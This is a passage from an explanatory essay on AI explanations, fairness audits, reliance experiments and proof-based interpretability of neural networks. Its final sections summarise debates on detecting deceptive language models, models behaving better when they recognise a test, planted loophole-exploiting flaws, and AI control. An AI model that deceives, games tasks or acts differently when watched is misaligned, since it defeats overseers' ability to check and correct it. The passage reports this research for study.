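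Such gaps can mislead an auditor about fairness. Suppose the lender's model approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B, a difference of 12 percentage points. A simpler model meant to explain it approves 55% of A and 50% of B, a difference of 5 points. The explanation understates the disparity by 7 points because its approval rate is 1 point too low for A and 6 points too high for B. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the error in the disparity equals the difference between the two groups' average errors, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. An auditor who has the model's decisions and knows each applicant's group can avoid this error by counting the approvals directly.

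### Choosing between explanations, data and access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at least be able to submit cases to a system and see the results, because this provides concrete evidence of how it behaves in practice. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors often need more. Access to a model's internal numbers lets them search for failures more effectively and interpret the model more thoroughly, and access to its documentation and training data lets them examine how the company built it.

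The best kind of access depends on the auditor's question. If the lender's model is linear or a decision tree, an auditor who can see inside it can check whether it uses the area rating, without any queries or explanations. If it is a large neural network, she could see every weight and still not know. With any of these models, she would need a sample of decisions from each group to measure the gap in approval rates.

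Explanations help an auditor more when queries are limited. A program can process 300 pairs of applications almost instantly, so replacing them with one query saves little time. But if the lender allows only ten queries, or if loan officers must process each application by hand, a truthful counterfactual could make an otherwise impossible audit possible.

Explanations can also point to an input that nobody suspected, as with the red sports cars, and the auditor can follow this up even if she doesn't trust the lender. If the lender tells a refused applicant that a better area rating would have secured the loan, the auditor can check by submitting the same application with the better rating. But she still has to test the 300 pairs if the lender's explanations never mention the area.

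## Whether explanations lead people to trust the right systems

An auditor can run thousands of tests before judging a model, but a loan officer usually has only a few minutes to decide whether to follow its recommendation on a single file. The officer still has to make that decision even if, as Shen argues, trust does not require understanding. Designers often add explanations to help, and experiments can show whether the explanations work, provided that researchers measure the right thing.

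### Measuring trust and reliance

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust a system. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers gave an AI reviewer significantly higher trust scores when it fully explained its comments than when it gave no explanation. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many studies, found a weak correlation of 0.194 between explainability and trust, which would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

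Neither result shows that people trusted the right systems. A higher trust score is an improvement if people had been ignoring reliable advice, but not if they now believe wrong advice. Researchers therefore also observe what people do, and Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. One common measure is agreement, the share of decisions in which the person and the AI give the same answer. People rely on a system appropriately if they avoid both over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

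Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 files, and the model's yes-or-no advice is right on 80 of them. The table compares three invented results.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72% | 76 |
| Persuasive explanations | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 94% | 78 |
| Explanations that expose mistakes | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 92 |

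Persuasive explanations raise the officer's agreement with the model from 72% to 94%, and she makes two more correct decisions. But her over-reliance rises from 40% to 90%, and she would do better to accept every recommendation, which would give her 80 correct decisions. When explanations expose the model's mistakes, she agrees with it less often than when they are persuasive, and she makes far better decisions.

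The table does not show whether the model misled the officer or whether she would have made the same mistakes alone. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask people to answer before they see the advice. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Trust ratings are a poor substitute for these counts, because people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

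### Accurate information about an unfair model

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether people would trust a model that plainly did not deserve it. Using records of about 20,000 people who had taken the American bar exam, they built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because few candidates fail, the model was right 93.7% of the time, but this was less accurate than predicting that everyone would pass, which would have been right 94.8% of the time.

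Participants saw one of three amounts of information. The smallest version gave the candidate's profile, the prediction and some background, including that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. The middle version added accuracy statistics. The fullest version also had charts of the candidate's characteristics and short profiles of three similar candidates. Everything in it was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender. For example, it showed the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which hid that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

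The 83 participants, in three groups of 27 or 28, each judged whether eight candidates would pass. People who saw the fullest explanation agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and their over-reliance rate was 89.3%, compared with 75.3%. The average trust score was 16.8 with the smallest explanation, 20.1 with the middle one and 25.3 with the fullest, though only the difference between the smallest and fullest was statistically significant. Satisfaction was also higher with the fullest explanation, at 34.2 compared with 26.4 for the others.

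The results on fairness were weaker. On a scale from 1 to 7, the group that saw the smallest version rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9, significantly lower than the 4.8 from each of the other two groups. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people who saw the smallest version mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either other group. Nobody in any group worked out the whole rule.

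The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed modest differences, so the non-significant ratings do not show that the extra information had no effect. The participants were also online workers with nothing at stake, and the researchers had chosen the information to distract them. The experiment shows that accurate information can make people trust a bad model, but not that a good explanation would. "This model fails Black men and passes everyone else" would have explained the model completely, and few participants would probably have missed the problem.

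### When an explanation reveals the bias

Even a clear explanation may not change someone's mind. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to judge the fairness of re-arrest predictions from a model trained on the COMPAS data. Explanations of individual cases exposed unfair treatment better than general descriptions of the model. Counterfactuals were the most effective because they could state that a defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been of another race. But they lowered fairness ratings only among participants who already thought using race was unfair, and about a third thought it was fair or were neutral.

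Bias is harder to recognise when it comes through a proxy feature. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, took real records of small loans and added an invented gender and university for each borrower. They then trained models biased against women. In the applications people saw, the model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time. One version used gender directly, while others used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college.

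Each of the 350 participants judged ten applicants with the model's help, received some information about bias, and then judged ten more. There were six groups, because each of three set-ups came with or without explanations:

- The model used gender, and participants later learned that it was biased.
- The model used university, and participants later learned that it was biased and which universities were associated with women.
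- The model used university, and participants later learned that it was biased and that models can discriminate through proxies, but not which universities were associated with women.

The explanations were bar charts showing how much each feature counted for or against the applicant. In the first ten decisions, the charts helped people notice the bias when the model used gender but not when it used the applicant's university. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women, which made their decisions less equal. Even people who recognised the bias were more likely to go along with it. Some participants who saw that a women's college had counted against an applicant concluded that it must be a bad college.

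Explanations also made people's predictions more accurate, probably because the researchers had assigned genders so that women in the records repaid less often. Following the bias therefore helped people match the records. A measure that counts only correct predictions would wrongly count this as better reliance on the model. A lender whose records contain past discrimination could make the same mistake when it measures whether its staff rely on a model appropriately.

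After the first ten decisions, Goyal and colleagues told participants the model's approval rates for men and women, a measure of demographic parity, and that it had failed the 80% rule. When the model used university and people also had explanations, this information led them to rate the model as less fair and approve more women, which made their decisions significantly more equal. Without explanations, people recognised the proxy bias only if they also learned which universities were associated with women, and even then their decisions did not become significantly fairer. People seem to have learned from the measurement that there was a problem and from the explanation where to correct for it. Everyone received some information about bias between the two rounds, so practice may account for part of the change.

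Overall, people who had both explanations and information about the bias made no fairer decisions than people who had neither, though they recognised the bias more often. Telling people about the bias mostly undid the harm from the explanations. One participant still trusted the model and wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". A lender that already knows its model's approval rates could change the model instead of relying on staff to correct its decisions.

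### Explanations that make mistakes easy to find

Most experiments find smaller effects. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People made better decisions with AI advice and explanations than with no help, but only slightly better than with the advice alone. The comparison with advice alone covered 7,706 participants. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. The small average gain from adding explanations could mean that they rarely matter, or that they help in some situations and harm in others.

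Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a situation in which explanations help. Across five experiments, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

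The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in large mazes, but not in small or medium ones. Large mazes take a long time to solve, but people can quickly check whether a coloured line crosses a wall. Explanations helped less when the researchers replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", which were harder to check. People also relied less on wrong advice when they could earn more money for a correct answer.

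Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. In a simplified version, suppose the AI is wrong with probability q, an undetected mistake costs L, and a check that would reveal any mistake costs c. Checking is then worthwhile if

c < q × L.

If a loan officer's model is wrong 20% of the time and she would pay £50 to avoid a mistake, she should spend up to £10 worth of effort on checking. An explanation gives her a reason to check if it reduces that effort from £15 to £5, but not if it reduces it only to £14. If checking already took only £3 worth of effort, she would do it without an explanation. This may be why the highlighted route made no difference on small mazes, though Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on medium ones.

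Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. This fits the other experiments well. Correll's charts gave people no way to check the model's prediction. The bar charts in the lending study showed what the model had used but not whether the applicant would repay. Fok and Weld think that for most tasks, no type of explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

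Lending is mostly a task of this kind, because nobody can tell from a file whether the applicant will repay. But an officer can verify parts of a recommendation. If the explanation gave the income figure, for example, she could compare it with the applicant's payslip and catch the mistyped income. She would learn much less from an explanation showing only that income had lowered the score by 15 points.

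Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found a similar pattern among people who knew their subject. They ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players, 23 people in all, worked with 16 AI systems. For some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems, and then chose a final answer. Across 1,440 of these decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

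Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with a 12% increase in appropriate switching to the AI's answer. Players could compare such an explanation with the question in front of them. They were also drawn to quotations and to wording similar to the question's, but the best signs of a correct answer were that the explanation showed an understanding of the question and reasoned coherently. Citing evidence was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both a correct answer and players' choices.

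The 12% figure is a correlation, and AI systems may write better explanations when the question is easier for them. Explanations also had little influence overall. In the recordings, teams revising their answers cited explanations in 4.4% of decisions and agreement between the AI systems in 54.8%. The systems used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so players might have less to contribute alongside current ones.

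*Knowing (Not) to Know* suggests that explanations can also help without letting people verify a particular answer. In two experiments, domain experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. The researchers first explained the AI's overall logic to some of the experts, who became better at judging their own ability and so delegated more often and more effectively. A loan officer, for example, might learn that she is worse than the model at judging self-employed applicants. Fok and Weld's condition may therefore be too strict for decisions about who should handle a case, but it remains a good test for explanations of a specific answer.

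### Confidence scores and track records

People who cannot verify a model's answer can still use its confidence score to judge how likely the answer is to be right, if the scores are calibrated, so that answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. They can test calibration without interpreting the model. Suppose an officer gets 80% of difficult files right by herself, whatever the model's confidence. She should follow the model when its confidence is 95% and her own judgement when it is 70%. But she cannot tell from the score which of the answers with 70% confidence are wrong, whereas a good explanation might help her identify them.

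Many systems also give poorly calibrated scores. In the trivia tournaments, when the players and the AI disagreed, confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another answered nitrogen with 87%. A player who trusted the more confident system would have been wrong, but anyone who knew that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 could check that the answer was element 7, nitrogen.

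People can rely on an AI too much or too little even when its confidence scores are well calibrated. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave doctors 30 cases to diagnose with a simulated AI whose confidence was calibrated. After each case, the doctors learned the right diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Their overall trust in the AI seems to have affected how they treated its advice on the next patient.

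Srinivasan and Thomason adjusted an AI's explanations to how much people trusted it. The AI gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. Across experiments with doctors making diagnoses and members of the public answering science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Always giving doctors reasons for the AI's answer made their diagnoses less accurate. Another AI model had written an argument for every option, so these reasons could sound plausible even when the answer was wrong.

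Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. On the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance, although it gave them no new information. Each group had only 20 doctors, and the method depends on people reporting their trust after every case. The researchers could not infer trust accurately enough from behaviour alone.

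People can also judge a system by its track record. The trivia players knew nothing about the AI systems at first, but they saw which answers were right and wrong as they played. When a team's two AI systems disagreed, how often the team picked the right AI answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. Players were slower to act on bad records. In another part of the game, they could stop an AI teammate from answering on its own, and 73% of the time they did so later than would have been best.

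Explanations may also be more useful when people learn the correct answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. Only ten of the studies had conditions with this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

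The difference may arise because people learn from feedback which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result. The comparison also does not show that explanations made people perform worse, because people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone, even without explanations.

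A loan officer would get much less feedback than the participants in these experiments. She may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she gets no feedback on refusals. She could learn from experience that the model approves too many bad borrowers, but not that it turns away too many good ones.

A good overall record can also hide discrimination. The bar exam model was 93.7% accurate, but it predicted that all the Black men would fail, when only a fraction did. Participants would have learned this if they had seen its record for Black men separately.

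## Proof and interpretability in neural networks and language models

An auditor who knows nothing about how a network works can establish its exact accuracy only by trying every possible input, which is infeasible for most networks. If she knew how it worked, she might be able to skip most of the cases. The explanation would then make the proof feasible, so the two would no longer be competing alternatives. Proof may also help explanation, since an account of a network can be wrong in ways that nobody notices without a rigorous check.

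Most research on this belongs to "mechanistic interpretability", which tries to work out what procedure a network has learned by studying its internal numbers.

### How understanding shortens a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had about 8,300 learned parameters. Running a model on all 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million) proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations (140 trillion).

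The researchers then worked out how the models found the largest number. A transformer's "attention" sets how much weight each part of its input gets. In these models, raising a number by one multiplied its weight by about 3.4, and the model copied whatever had the most weight. Given 42, 41, 20 and 10, it would put about 77% of the weight on 42 and nearly all the rest on 41.

Because the model blends its inputs in this way, a proof can skip many of them. For example, Gross and colleagues prove that the model must be right on the input 12, 30, 50, 41 if it is right on two other sets of sequences. The first set is every sequence that contains 50, ends in 41 and otherwise uses only 50, 41 and 12. The second is the same set with 30 in place of 12. The proof therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it can calculate each part of the model's contribution once and reuse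 the results. It takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input, and it guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

Even shorter proofs check only pairs of numbers. They rely on more of the explanation, for example by treating attention as if it depended only on a number's size, which is very nearly true.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
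|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Check pairs | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column shows how many quantities would still need measuring to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer to measure.

The models are equally accurate in all three rows, but the guarantee weakens because a proof must use the worst case for anything it leaves out. Suppose two parts of a model add to a score, and both depend on the same input. When the input is low they contribute 5 and 1, and when it is high they contribute 1 and 5, so the total is always 6. A proof that bounds each part separately can only guarantee a total of at least 1 + 1 = 2. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this loss by moving the variation that two parts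 share into one of them. Without this step, the 70.2% guarantee fell to 34.9%, and some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was also usually tighter when the explanation fit the model better, meaning that the model's attention depended almost entirely on the size of the number.

Small errors are the main obstacle to doing this for larger networks. Gross and colleagues could approximate the whole attention calculation with little error. But when they approximated each of its components and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up.

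### Using proofs to compare explanations

Proofs can also help settle disagreements between researchers. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn to combine two shuffles of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had explained these networks in two different ways.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues wrote programs that take a network and an explanation of it and calculate a minimum accuracy for the network. The programs must never overstate the accuracy, whatever explanation they receive, so a bad explanation makes the minimum too low to be useful. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. A new one that combined elements of both guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and calculating the guarantee was three times as fast as trying every pair of shuffles.

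A threefold saving is modest, and the explanation may not fit the other 55% of the networks as well. But the result is a reason to prefer the new explanation whether or not anyone finds it convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) applies the same standard to networks that do clock arithmetic, and gives a formal proof of how they carry out a step that earlier accounts left unexplained.

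People had to write a new proof for each kind of task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sketches a way to automate this with a "crosscoder", a second network that redescribes a model's activity, across many layers at once, as a short list of features. Ideally each feature stands for something a person would recognise. The proof then adds up how far this description may be from the real model:

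error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from that layer.

K is the largest factor by which the layer can increase the difference between two inputs. If K were 3 for every layer, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 590 after ten layers, even if the layers added no error of their own.

The main test model wrote simple stories and had 33 million parameters, or learned numbers. The guarantees were meaningful within single layers of one type, but not for the whole model. This was partly because several features usually acted on a neuron together, so considering them one at a time was inaccurate. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total. Retraining the crosscoder raised this to 80% but also increased its reconstruction error by about 20%.

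Another option is to estimate a network's average output instead of analyzing its worst case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this without running any inputs through the network. They calculate how each layer changes the average and spread of the inputs, along with finer details of how the units vary together. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this beat random sampling across a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer. This could be valuable for auditors, since tests on samples tend to miss rare failures.

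However, these networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a simple formula, whereas nobody has a formula for what people will ask a chatbot. The method also gives an estimate rather than a guarantee. The theorems limit its average error over many random networks, so it could still be badly wrong about a particular one.

### Circuits that provably match the network

A proof allows for errors in the explanation it is based on, but someone who only reads the explanation is not protected from those errors. Many explanations of neural networks consist of a "circuit", a subset of the network's parts that supposedly produces some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing all the other parts at zero or at their average values, running some examples and checking that the output hardly changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan,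 2026) shows that a circuit can pass this test and still fail on inputs almost identical to the tested examples.

They require the circuit to match the full network throughout a region around each example:

for every input z in the region, ‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ.

To check this, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use a standard verification tool to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. Their algorithm starts with the whole network and removes one part at a time, as long as the tool can still prove this bound.

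They compared this method with ordinary sampling on image networks like those in an annual competition for verification tools. The images showed handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). Each part was a single neuron in the digit networks and a filter, which detects one visual pattern, in the others.

| Images | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Average parts, sampled | Average parts, proved | Time to find a proved circuit |
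|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits matched, as the proofs guaranteed. They had only one to three more parts on average than the sampled circuits, so the sampled circuits were mostly close to a correct answer. But sampling took less than a second, and the verification tools cannot yet handle the largest models.

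A proved circuit may still mislead its reader. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example that translates easily to lending. Suppose a network receives two yes-or-no facts about an applicant, whether she lives in a good area and whether she has a clean payment record, and its decision always equals the payment record. One part of the network passes on the payment record and is a complete circuit by itself. Two other parts also form a complete circuit. One passes on the area and the other outputs whether the two facts differ, which together are enough to recover the payment record.

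Both circuits match the network perfectly, and removing any part of either breaks the match. An auditor who saw only the larger one might conclude that the lender considers where people live, although the area never changes a decision. Finding the smallest possible circuit would help here. Hadad and colleagues give an algorithm for this, but it can take very long to run, and the smallest circuit is not necessarily the most informative.

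Explanations that list inputs instead of internal parts have a similar problem. A "sufficient" explanation names facts about an applicant that guarantee the decision even if the other facts vary within set limits. An auditor cannot find one by testing each fact separately. If a lender approves anyone with either a high income or large savings, an applicant with both would still be approved after losing either one, but not after losing both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by bounding the combined effect of many inputs at once, which made it possible to explain a larger image network than exact methods could handle.

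Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is harder still. For networks that add up a separate function of each input, like Caruana's simplest readable models, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that once inputs can interact, even in small groups, the worst case may require exponentially many checks. The number is manageable if few of the groups overlap, or if the auditor accepts a stricter definition of "sufficient" that may produce a longer explanation. Limiting how inputs interact therefore makes a model easier to read and its explanations easier to prove.

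### Feature labels that change with a synonym

Language models are too large for most of these methods, and their individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a replacement network to imitate part of the model using features that are easier to label. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activity from a few active features, while a transcoder imitates the layer's calculation. People then read the replacement's features as if they belonged to the model.

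Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable those features are in GPT-2 and four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen families. In one example, a request about growing a pathogen activated features for the biological sense of "culture". After a small rewording, the strongest features concerned workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on these features would have blocked the first request and allowed the second.

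To measure this, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after a change of wording:

overlap = features in both lists / features in either list.

Replacing one word with a dictionary synonym left an overlap of between 0.27 and 0.70 in the worst-affected layer, depending on the model and type of replacement. Roughly 8 to 17 of the 20 listed features stayed the same. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, or roughly 2 to 11 features.

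Some of this instability comes from the underlying model, which may process a sentence differently when a dictionary synonym changes its meaning. Ladner and Althoff found that the model itself changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the one-word substitutions. Stable features are also not enough, because a replacement network that always displayed the same harmless features would score a perfect 1 without giving the auditor any information.

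They therefore also measured whether the replacement computes the same thing as the model. For a transcoder, the condition is that at every point in a region around the original sentence,

|layer's output − transcoder's output| ≤ δ

for each number in the output. Searching for bad cases shows that δ must be at least a certain size, and a verification tool proves that it need not exceed another. The true value lies in between. For GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the replacements really did become less faithful there. Ladner and Althoff think the later ones may be too inaccurate to interpret meaningfully.

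At layer 6 of GPT-2, retraining a sparse autoencoder with the verification tool in mind reduced the proved limit on δ by about 90%. It also left an average of 13.9 features active at a time, 81% fewer than before, which should make them easier to read. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived every change of wording in the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the instability of the model itself, which a faithful replacement network cannot remove.

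These guarantees cover one layer at a time. To certify a whole model, someone would have to prove that every possible output of one layer falls inside the region checked for the next layer. In one test at layer 6, that region was about five times too small. Even a complete certificate would not show that the replacement had a feature for every dangerous idea in the model.

### Explaining a proof to someone who cannot read it

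A proof about a system can be as hard to read as the system itself. For example, a verification tool might prove that a bank's software cannot approve a payment without an identity check, but the compliance officer who has to act on the result may see only a list of codes.

Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, train one small network to turn such certificates into English and another to turn the English back into a certificate. A program then compares the two certificates:

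soundness = facts in both certificates / facts in the reconstructed one.

If the explanation includes a manager's review that is not in the proof, the review should appear in the reconstructed certificate and lower the score. Omissions do not lower the score, because a readable summary may have to leave out details.

On 420 certificates about financial compliance, 90.0% of the explanations passed, compared with 76.1% for the best of 16 pairings of large language models. The system tries several ways of writing an explanation and uses the comparison program to help choose among them. When it used only the best one, 61.7% passed.

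A bank could still use the program to hold back explanations that fail the test. But passing shows only that a second network, trained together with the first, can recover the facts. A compliance officer might still not understand them, or might not notice that the proof concerned the wrong rule.

### Interpretability as a substitute for a specification

The compliance rule is at least stated precisely, but nobody has an agreed specification for honesty or good intentions in a large language model. A developer can test a model's accuracy by asking it questions with known answers, but this doesn't test its honesty, because an honest model may be mistaken and a deceptive one may tell the truth until it has something to gain from lying.

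In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that developers need to look inside language models because the models' behaviour emerges in training instead of being programmed directly. Training could therefore produce a tendency to deceive that nobody intended. Amodei says that asking a model about this is unreliable, just as it is unreliable to ask people whether they are terrorists. He hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reveal deception, a desire for power and other faults. His argument extends the incompleteness argument from lending and medicine to AI systems in general.

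Researchers have made some progress in interpreting language models. Anthropic found over 30 million features in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can follow its steps from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". They can also strengthen a feature and watch the model's behaviour change, which is better evidence of what the feature does than its label alone. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff could certify the tools for reading individual layers but not a whole model.

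Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda used to hold a view like Amodei's, but now thinks it involves a double standard. People rightly point out that a clever model could fake good behaviour, but overlook equally serious problems with reading its internals. Current tools make errors, and researchers can never be sure they haven't missed something. Finding a circuit for deception would be informative, but failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

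One commenter on Nanda's post suggested a way round this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out any deception hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for about 20–50% of the small pieces of models they were meant to explain. Rebuilding a model from its features might also carry over behaviour nobody understood, for example in the exact strength of each feature. The proposal resembles a compact proof and shares the problem that many small errors may add up to a large one.

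Nanda recommends combining several imperfect methods. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of deceptive models, and an interpretability test also misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

If two tests miss the same deceptive models, the second adds nothing. Interpretability is therefore most useful where its errors differ from those of other tests. To miss fewer than one deceptive model in 1,000, a developer would need five such tests with unrelated errors, but a model capable enough to fool one test might well fool several. Nanda doubts that any combination of current methods can be that reliable for systems far more intelligent than people, though many AI systems doing research might find better methods.

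### Interpretability in audits

Amodei describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the tools were necessary. The teams also knew there was a flaw to find, which someone auditing a new model would not know.

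Experiments on behaviour had already revealed a good deal. Amodei mentions many in which models lied or deceived after researchers guided their training in a somewhat artificial way. Nanda lists other approaches that need no access to a model's internal activity, such as reading the reasoning it writes before answering, asking many copies the same question to look for inconsistencies, and giving a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Another commenter objects that companies train their products hard to seem friendly, so a commercial model's answers may reveal less than those of a model built for research. In that case, the commercial model's internal activity might be better evidence than its answers.

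Interpretability can also improve behavioural tests. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. If researchers can find the internal activity associated with recognising a test, they can weaken it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, without needing a complete explanation of the model. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that this simple adjustment worked better than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of tests. Partly for that reason, Nanda's team has stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now judges its methods by whether they help with specific safety tasks.

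### Specifying safe effects instead of good intentions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a different approach, in which an AI system comes with a mathematical model of how it affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. Engineers already do something similar in narrow fields. For an AI system that controls a power grid, the model could be the equations that govern the grid, and the specification could require voltages to stay within certain limits. The system's intentions would not matter as long as it could not push the voltages outside those limits.

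One objection to relying on proof is that few dangers are easy to describe formally. An AI system that advises loan applicants could harm them by exaggerating what they can afford, and proving that it won't would require a mathematical model of how people respond to advice. The guarantee wouldn't cover anything that model left out. The requirement "do not harm the applicant" is also incomplete, because it doesn't fully specify what counts as harm.

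A defender of the approach could reply that a partial specification is still useful. Proving that a system cannot move money without a customer's signature does not require a definition of a good life. Researchers who study "AI control" reason in a similar way. One of them wrote in reply to Nanda that they usually assume the methods Nanda lists for detecting bad intentions will fail, and rely mostly on things the AI cannot do. This works best when the dangerous actions pass through a few points that people can guard, and less well when a system affects the world mainly through what it says to people.

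Even if little can be proved about a network as large as a modern language model, a verifier can often check the model's output instead, as with Claude's proofs about open-source libraries. But a system that holds conversations or makes thousands of quick decisions cannot attach a proof to each reply or decision, so any guarantee would have to cover the network itself. Gross and colleagues argue that such proofs will have to be compact for large models, and in their experiments, finding compact proofs required understanding how the model works.
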